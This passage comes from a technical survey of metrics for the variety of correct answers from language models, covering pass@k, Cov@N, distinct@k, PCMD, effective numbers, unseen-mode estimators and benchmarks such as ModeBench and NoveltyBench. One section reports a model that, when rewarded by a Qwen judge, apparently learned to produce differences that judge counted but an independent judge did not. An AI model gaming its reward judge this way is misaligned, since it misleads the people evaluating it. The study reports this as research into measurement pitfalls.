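The researchers used the judge's groups as the standard for testing measures based on word overlap, embeddings, the share of distinct equations and Reasoning Path Divergence. For each problem, they built two equally large sets of correct solutions, one with exactly one more approach than the other. A good measure should give the set with more approaches the higher score, and a random measure would do so half the time.

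The measures did reasonably well at telling sets with one approach from sets with two, but became unreliable at telling two from three or three from four. A likely reason is that once both sets contain several approaches, accidental differences in wording can outweigh the effect of adding another. The pattern was the same on harder, olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. When the researchers compared individual pairs of solutions instead of sets, Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than counting shared two-word sequences.

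### Pass@k rises while approaches disappear

The study measures variety with Cov@N, the expected number of different approaches among N correct samples. If the judge sorts M correct samples into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is

Cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)].

Each term is the chance that a random selection of N samples includes approach i. It is the usual pass@k estimator with "uses approach i" in place of "is correct". The last column of the triangle problem's table is therefore Cov@3 under each rule.

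In terms of the mode shares, the quantity is

Cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N].

Cov@N depends only on q, whereas pass@k on one problem depends only on P. Among the policies from the second section, Cov@16 is 3.96 for A, 1.00 for B and 2.68 for C, so A, the most even policy, now ranks first. Unlike pass@k, Cov@N doesn't measure how often a model is correct, so a model that is almost always wrong can still score well if its few correct answers are varied.

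The researchers trained two models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems from the MATH training set. Pass@32 rose for both models while Cov@16 fell.

| Model | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after | Cov@16 before | Cov@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 64.4% | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% | 71.7% | 1.96 | 1.76 |

The pass@32 results came from OlympiadBench, while the cov@16 results came from MATH problems that had at least three workable approaches and on which every version of the 3-billion-parameter model gave at least 16 correct answers out of 64. The results therefore don't show pass@32 rising on the same problems where approaches disappeared.

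On the second set, though, pass@32 could hardly have risen or shown a loss of variety. Sixteen correct answers out of 64 suggest a P of at least about 0.25, which already puts pass@32 at 0.9999. A greater concern is that these problems came from the same MATH training set that the researchers used for GRPO, so the loss of variety might be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

The fall in Cov@16 appears robust for the smaller model. Over three training runs, Cov@16 after GRPO averaged 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead of GPT-5.2, it still fell, from 2.13 before GRPO to 1.79 after.

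Training methods that reward variety in the text did not prevent the loss. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, one of the papers that misinterpreted pass@k, introduced a bonus for correct answers that differ in wording or equations. Another method, DQO, rewards differences between embeddings. Across three runs of each version, average Cov@16 ranged from 1.61 to 1.75, about the same as for GRPO. When the wording bonus increased variety in the text, 80.6% of the increase came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

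### Rewarding the judge's groups

The researchers also tried to reward different approaches directly. During training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model grouped the correct answers to each problem by approach, and each correct answer received a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the size of its group. Four correct answers would receive a total bonus of 4 if they all used different approaches and 2 if they all used the same one. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, served as an independent judge.

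| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@32 | Cov@16, Qwen judge | Cov@16, GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| GRPO with the judge's bonus | 65.0% | 1.66 | 1.43 |

With the bonus, Cov@16 fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge used in training, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the Qwen judge before training and fewer afterward. The model apparently learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted and GPT-5.2 did not. Two other bonus formulas gave a similar result, and with all three, GPT-5.2 found fewer approaches than it did after ordinary GRPO.

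The experiment covers only one small model, so a stronger judge or a larger model might do better. But the result is a good reason not to evaluate a model with the same judge that supplied its reward. Pass@k would have revealed little here, since the version with the fewest approaches had a slightly higher pass@32 than ordinary GRPO.

### When more approaches help

Using more approaches can still make repeated sampling more effective. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write several different plans for each problem and had smaller models follow them. They compared sets with the same number of attempts but different numbers of plans. With 16 attempts from Qwen2.5-3B, pass@16 was 81.7% when all the attempts followed one plan and 86.2% when they were divided among four. For Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 attempts rose from 45.0% to 57.4%.

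The expected accuracy of a single attempt was the same in every set, so the gain came from the mixture of plans. This fits the earlier result on splitting samples between strategies that fail on different problems. The gain was smaller when a model devised its own plans. GPT-4o-mini's pass@16 rose by 5.3 percentage points with plans from GPT-5.2 but by 2.1 points with its own.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solved each problem by three approaches, and another on responses that presented one approach in three formats. The copy trained on three approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the other on problems where the original model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry out the alternatives, its advantage was 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5).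 The results suggest that a model benefits mainly from approaches it can carry out, though 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit from others.

Many problems also have few workable approaches. The researchers found at least three for only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems they examined, compared with 32.9% of the MATH problems and 48.6% of the OlympiadBench problems. A low mode count on an easy benchmark may therefore reflect the problems more than the model.

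### Telling algorithms apart in code

Code gives researchers more to compare, because they can examine a program's text, its output and the steps it takes while running. *Beyond Pass@k*, a study of repetition among generated programs, uses the plagiarism detector JPlag, which largely ignores variable names and formatting. In one example, two programs that differ mainly in their variable names have a JPlag similarity of 1.00 but a word overlap of only 0.45. Two programs with different structures have a JPlag similarity of 0.68 and a word overlap of 0.56, so they look more alike than the first pair when measured by word overlap.

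By this measure, ordinary RLVR reduced variety in 57.2% of comparisons with the base model and increased it in 36.1%. Training on pass@k increased it in 66.9%. That increase need not mean that the correct programs became more varied, because the JPlag scores cover all sampled programs, including those that fail the tests. It therefore may not conflict with the argument that pass@k training gives no direct reward for a second correct solution. JPlag also compares implementations, which can look quite different even when they use the same algorithm.

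Zhang and Lu propose comparing what programs do as they run. Their method, BehaveSim, records the sequence of partial solutions a program passes through, such as the order in which it visits the nodes of a tree. It aligns the sequences from two programs, allowing for one to move faster than the other, and turns the distance between them into a similarity score. The table compares BehaveSim with three other measures. The scores are averages over several pairs of each kind, and a score of 1 means identical.

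| Kind of pair | Example | Code structure | Embedding | Output | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code and results, different steps | Matrix multiplication with reordered loops | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different steps and results | Visiting the nearest or the farthest city next | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, similar steps and results | Recursive and iterative depth-first search | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
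| Different code and steps, similar results | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

BehaveSim is the only one of the four that rates the third kind of pair as clearly the most similar. But Zhang and Lu built the test around differences in behavior, which favors their method. Many programmers would call matrix multiplication with reordered loops the same algorithm, despite the score of 0.56. The method also applies only to programs that build or improve a solution in steps.

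*How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) instead used a small Llama model to decide whether two correct programs used the same algorithm. It estimated the expected number of algorithms in a set with the formula that the 2026 study later used for Cov@N. On introductory problems from the programming site AtCoder, GPT-4o had a pass@10 of 94%, compared with 88% for a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But GPT-4o's correct programs used fewer algorithms, averaging 1.30 over sets of up to 25 programs, compared with 1.78 for DeepSeek and 2.35 for people. GPT-4o produced only 20 programs per problem and DeepSeek produced 100, which may explain part of the difference.

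The judge made some clear mistakes. One problem was to count the three-digit passwords with digits from 1 to N. The judge decided that calculating N³ and listing every password used similar logic, because both count the same combinations. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, especially about programs with very different text. Lee and colleagues report that some considered breadth-first and depth-first search the same way of traversing a graph, while others did not.

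Even if the judge's decisions about pairs are consistent, the number of algorithms counted may depend on which program is picked first. Lee and colleagues' procedure picks a program at random, groups it with every program that the judge labels similar, and repeats this with the remaining programs. Suppose the judge matches program A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The procedure then counts one algorithm if it starts from B, but two if it starts from A.

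Another approach is to label each program with an algorithm from a fixed list. *PRISM* (2026) uses a language model to choose among 39 algorithms that another model had compiled from 1,000 generated answers. A fixed list makes counts easier to compare across problems, but it may omit algorithms that rarely appear in generated code.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) labels programs at three levels: the general paradigm, such as simulation; the specific technique; and the data structure. The labels were applied to 7,623 pairs of human-written programs that model judges had selected as algorithmically different. If only the paradigm counts, 43% of the pairs are different. Including the technique raises this to 69%, and including the data structure raises it to 91%. The remaining 9% have identical labels at all three levels, even though the judges had called them different.

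They also estimated variety from embeddings, using the Vendi score, which turns the similarities within a set into an effective number of different items. The sets of human programs, typically about 25 per problem, had an average score of 14.3. Lee and colleagues' judge found only about three algorithms in 25 human programs for AtCoder's introductory problems. The problems differ, but much of this gap probably comes from how each method distinguishes programs, since embeddings also reflect differences that a judge of algorithms would ignore.

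The gap between models and people also depends on the level. Jangra and Muresan took two human programs for each problem and checked whether ten other programs included a match for both. When the two human programs differed in paradigm, ordinary samples from Gemma-4-31b matched both on 28% of problems. Asking the model for a new solution each time raised this to 61%, compared with 70% for programs by other people. When the two differed only in data structure, the same prompting reached 23%, compared with 80% for people.

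## Metrics that count distinct correct solutions

Once a rule has sorted the correct answers to a problem into modes, a metric converts the resulting counts into a score. Metrics differ mainly in what they hold fixed, such as the number of attempts or the number of correct answers. This choice determines how much the score depends on accuracy and how much a rare solution adds to it.

### Distinct@k

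Distinct@k is the expected number of different solution modes among k samples. One sample is correct and uses mode i with probability P·qᵢ, so all k samples miss that mode with probability (1 − P·qᵢ)^k. Adding up the chances of finding each mode gives

distinct@k = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − P·qᵢ)^k].

Distinct@k fixes the number of attempts at k, and wrong answers use up some of them. When k is 1, distinct@k equals P. As k becomes very large, it approaches the number of modes the model can produce. In between, it reflects both accuracy and variety, and the weight of each depends on k. The table shows this for the three policies with four possible solutions.

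| Policy | P | Distinct@1 | Distinct@4 | Distinct@16 | Distinct@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (four equal modes) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 3.26 | 3.995 |
| B (one mode) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C (one main mode, three minor ones) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 2.62 | 3.87 |

C leads at k = 4 and A leads from k = 6 onward. A developer who trained A into C and checked only distinct@4 would see an improvement, although three of the four solutions had each shrunk from 25% of the correct answers to 5%. d'Aliberti and colleagues object to both distinct@k and pass@k for this reason.

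This is the right behavior for some purposes. Someone who can make only four attempts and wants as many different working solutions as possible should choose C. Distinct@4 is misleading only when read as a measure of how evenly the model uses its solutions.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also report distinct@k minus pass@k, which is the expected number of modes beyond the first. This gives B a score of zero at every k, as it should. It does not remove the effect of accuracy, though, and at k = 4 it still puts C (0.53) slightly ahead of A (0.51). Cov@N removes that effect by holding the number of correct answers fixed instead.

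A change in average distinct@k over a benchmark may come from a handful of problems, because a problem with 200 possible modes can outweigh dozens of problems with two modes each.

### Rarefaction and UCC@k

As with pass@k, the best way to estimate distinct@k is to draw a larger pool of n samples and average over every possible choice of k from it. If the pool contains sⱼ correct answers in mode j, the average is the Cov@N estimator with the wrong answers left in the pool:

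Σⱼ [1 − C(n − sⱼ, k) / C(n, k)].

In the earlier pool of 10 answers with 3 correct, suppose two of the correct answers use factoring and one uses the quadratic formula. For k = 2, factoring contributes 1 − 28/45 and the formula contributes 1 − 36/45, for a total of 0.578. This is 2/45 higher than the Pass@2 of 0.533 because 2 of the 45 possible pairs contain both methods.

Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. Howard Sanders developed the technique in 1968 to compare seabed samples of different sizes, since larger samples nearly always contain more species. His version overestimated the number of species. *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (Hurlbert, 1971) gave the formula above for the expected number of species in a smaller random sample.

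Lee and colleagues, who introduced the QUATRO training algorithm, call the estimator Unique Correct Count, or UCC@k. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 MATH problems with QUATRO and with several rival algorithms, drew 256 answers to each test problem, and grouped the correct ones into clusters. The table gives UCC@256 for QUATRO, GRPO and a related algorithm called GPG. The last column, GPG's pass@1 multiplied by 256, shows how many correct GPG answers there were to cluster.

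| Benchmark | GRPO | GPG | QUATRO | Correct answers per problem from GPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 16.2 | 73.3 | 97.2 | 176.6 |
| AMC23 | 27.0 | 84.1 | 100.6 | 132.2 |
| AIME24 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| AIME25 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Minerva | 12.8 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 48.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.9 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 81.4 |

The comparison between GRPO and GPG on MATH500 illustrates what pass@k leaves out. The two models have nearly the same pass@1 (70.0% and 69.0%) and pass@256 (90.0% and 90.4%). Yet GPG's correct answers form more than four times as many clusters, which a difference in accuracy can't explain.

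It is less clear what the clusters represent. Lee and colleagues form them by text similarity, typically comparing the words in two answers and giving less weight to common words. QUATRO's count on MATH500 nearly doubles each time k doubles, from 13.2 at k = 32 to 25.7, 50.0 and then 97.2 at k = 256. A count of strategies would level off as the model ran out of them. A typical MATH500 problem is also very unlikely to have 97 methods of solution, since the study of strategy and phrasing found three or more workable approaches on only a third of the MATH problems it examined. Most of these clusters are probably different ways of writing up a few methods, so the results are good evidence that the text is more varied but only weak evidence that the mathematics is.

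Lee and colleagues print three answers from QUATRO and three from the GSPO algorithm to a question about cubic polynomials whose correct answer is 5. The GSPO answers are nearly identical, and all conclude 4. The QUATRO answers are clearly more varied, but they conclude 6, 3 and 5. Only one of the six answers is correct, so the examples show variety among attempts rather than among correct solutions.

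Lee and colleagues warn that UCC@k largely reflects correctness at small k, because there are often too few samples to reveal several modes, so they concentrate on k of 32 and above. The warning is sound, but the number of correct answers matters more than k. On AIME25, GPG averaged 11.8 correct answers per problem and 11.6 clusters, so nearly every correct answer formed its own cluster and UCC@256 was little more than a count of correct answers. AIME25 is also the only benchmark where GPG beat QUATRO, although Lee and colleagues state that QUATRO led on every benchmark.

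At least one of QUATRO's published UCC@k values on OlympiadBench must be wrong, because they fall from 15.80 at k = 32 to 11.32 at k = 64, and the expected number of clusters cannot fall as the number of samples grows. A value of 5.80 at k = 32 would fit the rest of the row.

A rarefaction curve can also show how many samples it takes to reach a given level of variety. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses curves this way for pools of ideas, measuring entropy instead of a count. One prompting method needed an average of 7.4 outputs to match the entropy of the full pool from ordinary prompting, and another needed 17.9. The number of samples needed is more useful than the final total to someone who pays for each sample.

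### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

To remove accuracy altogether, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct samples use different modes. Two correct samples both use mode i with probability qᵢ², so

PCMD = 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ².

PCMD depends only on the mode shares. It is 0.75 for policy A, 0.27 for C and 0 for B, the order one would expect from a measure of balance.

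To estimate it, d'Aliberti and colleagues calculate the fraction of all pairs of correct answers to a problem that have different modes. In the pool with two factoring answers and one that uses the formula, two of the three pairs differ, so the estimate is 0.67. Putting the observed shares of 2/3 and 1/3 into the metric's formula would give 0.44, which is too low on average because it allows an answer to pair with itself. They then average over problems with equal weight so that easy problems, which produce many more correct pairs, don't dominate.

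Ecologists have also used this quantity for decades. Hurlbert described it as the proportion of possible encounters between individuals that would involve two different species. It is also closely related to rarefaction, because the expected number of modes in two correct samples, Cov@2, is exactly 1 + PCMD.

PCMD's main weakness is that two samples reveal little about rare modes. A model that uses one solution in 90% of its correct answers and twenty others in 0.5% each has a PCMD of 0.19. A model that divides its correct answers equally between two solutions scores 0.50, although it has 19 fewer solutions. PCMD measures how evenly a model spreads its correct answers much more than how many distinct solutions it finds. If the first model lost all twenty rare solutions, its score would fall by only 0.19.

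PCMD's scale is also easy to misread. With m equally common modes, PCMD is 1 − 1/m, so halving the number of modes lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 if there were ten, but from 0.50 to 0 if there were two. A problem with two solutions cannot score above 0.50, which makes averages hard to compare between benchmarks.

PCMD is also undefined when fewer than two of a problem's sampled answers are correct. With eight samples, a problem with P = 0.50 has a 96% chance of getting at least two correct answers, while one with P = 0.10 has only a 19% chance. Training that raises P therefore changes which problems enter the average. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of easy problems with a PCMD of 0.6 and the other half of hard problems with a PCMD of 0.2. If almost none of the hard problems have two correct answers before training and all of them do afterward, the average falls from about 0.6 to 0.4 even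 though the mode shares on each problem stay the same.

d'Aliberti and colleagues point out this risk. In comparisons between trained models they require at least 20 qualifying problems for each model, but they normally average each model over its own set. Restricting the comparison to problems that qualify under both models would remove the distortion, at the cost of leaving out the hardest ones. Even then, a problem with exactly two correct answers can only produce an estimate of 0 or 1, so the average needs many problems or many samples.

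One advantage of PCMD's insensitivity to rare modes is that labeling errors distort it less than they distort a raw count. Suppose a model has only one solution method, and a judge wrongly labels 2% of its correct answers as new methods, each different from the others. The raw count will be about three modes after 100 correct answers and about 21 after 1,000, while PCMD will be about 0.04 in both cases. Judges and annotators often disagree about strategies, so this is a strong practical reason to report PCMD alongside a count.

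### Effective numbers of modes

A count of modes treats a solution that appears once in 1,000 correct answers as equal to one that appears 900 times, while PCMD almost ignores it. Both belong to a single family of measures, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. The effective number of modes of order a is

(Σᵢ qᵢ^a)^(1/(1−a)).

At order 0, every mode contributes 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of modes. At order 2, the result is 1/Σᵢ qᵢ², or 1/(1 − PCMD). The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Higher orders give more weight to common modes.

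Gotelli and Chao (2013) describe these numbers as measures of diversity in units of equally abundant species. An effective number of 3 means that, at that order, the distribution is as diverse as three equally common modes. The table gives the values for the three policies and for the two distributions compared above.

| Mode shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four at 0.25 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
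| B: one at 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C: 0.85 and three at 0.05 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| Two at 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and twenty at 0.005 | 21 | 1.87 | 1.23 | 0.19 |

Effective numbers are easier to compare than entropies or PCMD scores. Eight equally common modes have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4 bits, although the second set is twice as large. Their effective numbers are 8 and 16 at every order.

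The ecologist Lou Jost argued in 2006 that the effective number should be called the "true" diversity. Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, objected that it is not what the name suggests. In the table, the distribution with 21 modes is either ten times as diverse as the one with two or a little over half as diverse, depending on the order, which supports some caution about the name. Hurlbert had gone further and recommended abandoning the term "species diversity", because collections of species have no natural ranking on a single scale. For language models, the practical answer is to report the effective number at two or more orders. If a training method raises it at order 0 and lowers it at order 2, the model has found new solutions but produces its most common one more often.

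The result also depends on whether one averages across problems before or after converting PCMD to an effective number. If one problem has a PCMD of 0 and another has 0.90, their effective numbers at order 2 are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. Converting the average PCMD of 0.45 gives only 1.8. Researchers who report effective modes should therefore state whether they averaged before or after converting.

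Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used order 1 to measure the variety of factual claims in open-ended answers. They asked 27 models questions on 155 topics, broke the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied each other. Variety had increased over three years in most model families. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, and every system produced less than a set of web search results. The study did not check whether the claims were true, so the variety it measured may include false claims.

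Their method also addresses a problem with equal sample sizes. A fixed number of samples may capture nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer and only part of what a varied one can produce, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Wright and colleagues instead cut every sample down to the same estimated sample coverage, which is the share of a model's probability that belongs to categories already seen. (This is yet another meaning of "coverage", separate from the three in the first section.)

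The last two rows of the table show the difference this makes. With 10 correct answers from each model, the expected number of modes is 2.0 for both. But those 10 answers cover 99.9% of the correct mass for the model with two modes and about 90% for the model with 21. The second model needs roughly 920 correct answers to reach 99.9%, and the expected number of modes is then 20.8. Matching coverage at 90% instead reverses the ranking, with about 1.8 expected modes for the model with two and 1.3 for the model with 21, so anyone using this method should report the coverage level.

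### Estimating modes that never appeared

A mode that makes up 1% of correct answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 correct answers. When it is absent, a count of observed modes omits it, but the rare modes that do appear give some indication of how much is missing.

The simplest estimate of the share of correct probability mass in unseen modes uses a method I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) states it for any stream of items, where the unseen share is about the number of items seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 100 correct answers include five whose modes appear only once, about 5% of the correct mass belongs to modes that have not appeared.

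To see why, we can set aside each of the 100 answers in turn and check whether its mode occurs among the other 99. For five of them it does not, so an answer drawn after 99 others would have used a new mode about 5% of the time. According to *Forking* (2026), the expected fraction of samples in once-seen modes after n + 1 draws exactly equals the expected total probability of unseen modes after n draws. That probability is also the slope of the rarefaction curve, because the curve rises exactly when a new sample belongs to a new mode.

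Between k = 128 and k = 256 on MATH500, QUATRO's UCC rose by 47.2, or 0.37 new clusters per additional attempt. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts were correct, so more than half of the correct ones started a new cluster. A method that found no new strategies but kept rewording old ones would produce such a curve.

The number of missing modes cannot be calculated from the unseen share alone, since 5% of the correct mass could be spread over five modes or five hundred. Ecologists also have estimators for the number of missing species, including Chao1, which Gotelli and Chao list among those that rely on the frequencies of rare species. Applied to modes, Chao1 estimates the number missing as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of modes seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice.

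The distribution with 21 modes is a favorable case for both estimates. On average, 100 correct answers reveal 8.9 of the modes, with 6.1 seen once and 1.5 seen twice. From these averages, Good's method estimates that 6.1% of correct answers fall in unseen modes, which is right. Chao1 adds 12.2 missing modes to the 8.9, for an estimated total of 21.1. Chao1 is this accurate because the twenty rare modes are all equally rare. If some were far rarer than the rest, the estimated total would be too low, which is why ecologists treat such estimates as lower bounds. The counts of modes seen once and twice also vary a lot between samples, so an estimate from a single run could easily be off by half.

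*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the once-seen fraction to facts in training data, and *Forking* uses it to predict how often a model will encounter an unfamiliar continuation of a familiar context. The estimate in *Forking* tracked how novelty varied with frequency but was too low overall.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, come closest to counting solutions. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many theorems a model could name if someone kept asking. They asked each of several models for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times. They discarded names they could not match to a page in a reference source such as Wikipedia, merged names that led to the same page, and used the theorems that appeared only a few times to estimate how many had not appeared. Estimating unseen solution modes requires the same verifying, merging and counting,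 so the method could carry over to the correct answers to a single problem.

The extrapolation changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Li and colleagues say that models typically reveal only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but in their own results seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total of theorems.

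The estimated totals are also doubtful, because some categories come out larger than the broader categories that contain them. For Mistral-7B, KnowSum estimates 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, it estimates 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds. Li and colleagues use a smoothed estimator because the plain version varies too much, but these contradictions suggest that smoothing did not solve the problem. They were extrapolating to 100 times as many answers as they had. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* advises extrapolating to no more than two or three times the smallest sample size when estimating the number of species. By that standard, someone with 64 correct answers to a problem could extrapolate to 128 or 192 answers, but not to the model's whole repertoire.

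Labeling errors are especially harmful here because they tend to create modes that appear once. A judge that wrongly labels 2% of answers as new would make a model with a single solution appear to have 2% of its correct mass in unseen modes. Biologists have the same problem when DNA sequencing errors look like rare species, and the microbial study corrects its counts before estimating. *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a KnowSum-style estimate to choose varied examples for a prompt, which raised accuracy by up to 2% to 6%. It treats every example that the clustering algorithm cannot place as its own cluster. This may be harmless for picking useful examples, but it would inflate an estimate of how many solutions a model can produce.

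### Open-ended tasks

Many requests, such as those for a riddle or a film recommendation, have no verifier. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) adapts mode counting to 1,100 such prompts. It treats two responses as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

They labeled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. Its labels matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. To score a language model, they draw 10 responses to each prompt and compare each new response with one member of every existing group, starting a new group if none matches. Their first metric, distinctₖ, is the number of groups.

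This metric uses a fixed number of responses but ignores their quality, so a model that few people would choose for its ideas can score highest. Of 20 models available in early 2025, the tiny Llama-3.2-1B had the most distinct responses, with 6.74 out of 10, compared with 2.88 for GPT-4o and 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their second metric, utilityₖ, combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who reads the responses in order and continues after each one with probability p, the user's patience:

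utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) × uᵢ × [1 if response i is new, otherwise 0].

Here uᵢ is the quality of response i, which a scoring model rates from 1 to 10, and the first factor puts the total on the same scale. With p = 0.8, Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. The best model was Gemma-2-2B, which is almost as small as Llama-3.2-1B. It produced 5.66 distinct responses and had a utility of 4.63.

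Utility can give too much credit for variety, whereas a measure of accuracy can give too little. A model that gives the same perfect response ten times scores 2.24, because only the first copy counts, while a model that gives ten different responses of quality 3 scores 3.00. A user who wants one excellent answer would prefer the first model, and setting the patience parameter to zero would reflect that preference.

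The same formula could be applied to problems with a verifier by setting quality to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It would then be a version of distinct@k that gives more weight to early attempts, and it would rise with P for the same reason. With ten attempts and a patience of 0.8, policy C would score 0.34, A 0.31 and B 0.21. Distinct@10 ranks A above C, by 2.61 to 2.16, because it gives a solution found on the tenth attempt the same weight as one found on the first.

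Errors by the grouping model affect both scores. If it wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, ten equivalent responses would count as two groups on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.76 implies that the grouping model errs less often than this on nearly identical responses. Still, small differences in score among the least varied models may come from grouping errors rather than real differences in variety.

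### The metrics side by side

The second column of the table assumes that accuracy rises while the mode shares stay the same. The entries for effective numbers are based on the model's true mode shares. An observed count of modes, however, rises with accuracy because more correct answers reveal more modes.

| Metric | Rises with P? | Needs mode labels? | Registers rare modes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | Yes | No | No |
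| Cover@τ | Yes, when a problem's P crosses τ | No | No |
| Distinct@k and UCC@k | Yes | Yes | Yes, if k is large enough |
| Cov@N | No | Yes | Yes, if N is large enough |
| PCMD and effective number of order 2 | No | Yes | Barely |
| Effective number of order 1 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Effective number of order 0 | No | Yes | Yes, equally with common ones |
| Good–Turing unseen share | No, for a fixed number of correct answers | Yes | Yes, their total share but not their number |
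| NoveltyBench's distinctₖ | Ignores correctness | Yes | Yes, if k is large enough |
| NoveltyBench's utilityₖ, scored by a verifier | Yes | Yes | Mainly those found early |

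## Experiments that measure correctness and variety separately

Researchers measuring the variety of correct solutions can mistake a rise in accuracy for a rise in variety, count a reworded answer as a new solution, or draw too few samples to find solutions that the model rarely produces. Several groups have recently built tasks and training runs that avoid at least one of these errors.

### A checker that identifies the solution

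D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark with five types of task. Its checker determines whether each answer is correct and, if so, which solution mode it belongs to. The checker is an ordinary program, so the count of modes doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Task | What the model must produce | Two correct answers count as the same if | Average known solutions, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
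| Graph coloring | Colors for the blank vertices of a graph | they assign the same colors | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target number | they differ only in the order of a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | they return the same four factors | 229 |
| MathIR | A list of operations that solves a linear equation | they pass through the same equations | 5 |
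| PantryPlan | A set of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | they use the same ingredients | 18.2 |

One of the graph problems has six vertices, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–5, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. The available colors are 1, 2 and 3, and vertices joined by an edge must have different colors. Vertices 1 and 6 already have color 2, and vertex 4 has color 1. The model must color vertices 2, 3 and 5.

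Vertex 2 is joined to vertex 1, so it can only be color 1 or 3. Vertices 3 and 5 are both joined to vertex 6, which rules out color 2. They are also joined to each other, so one must be color 1 and the other color 3. The valid answers are 113, 131, 313 and 331. ModeBench's checker accepts all four and records which one the model gave.

The benchmark has five difficulty levels, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per task. Level 1 graphs have three blank vertices and Level 2 graphs have four. For Levels 3 to 5, d'Aliberti and colleagues adjusted the problems until they were about as hard for progressively larger Qwen2.5 models as Level 1 was for the smallest one, which has half a billion parameters. The rule for telling solutions apart is the same at every level.

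Some of the rules draw very fine distinctions. In one Python problem, a function must return one factor for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. These numbers have 4, 2, 2 and 2 such factors, so there are 32 possible sets of results. Two functions count as different solutions if one returns 7 for 91 and the other returns 13, although few programmers would consider that difference important.

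### Accurate models that use few solutions

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On Levels 1 to 3, the models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. Their average PCMD, the chance that two correct answers use different modes, was 0.232. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly.

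More accurate models don't always give more varied answers, but the small model's higher score doesn't show that it has mastered more solutions. On the coloring problem above, a program that picked three colors at random would be right only 15% of the time (4 cases out of 27), yet its PCMD would be 0.75, the maximum for a problem with four solutions. A weak model's average PCMD also covers only the problems it can sometimes solve.

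The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on Level 3 graphs are more convincing because the model made no errors to complicate the comparison. It answered each of the 128 problems eight times, and all 1,024 answers were correct, so Pass@k was 100% at every k up to 8. Yet the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the model had used the known colorings equally often, about 19% of the pairs would have been identical.

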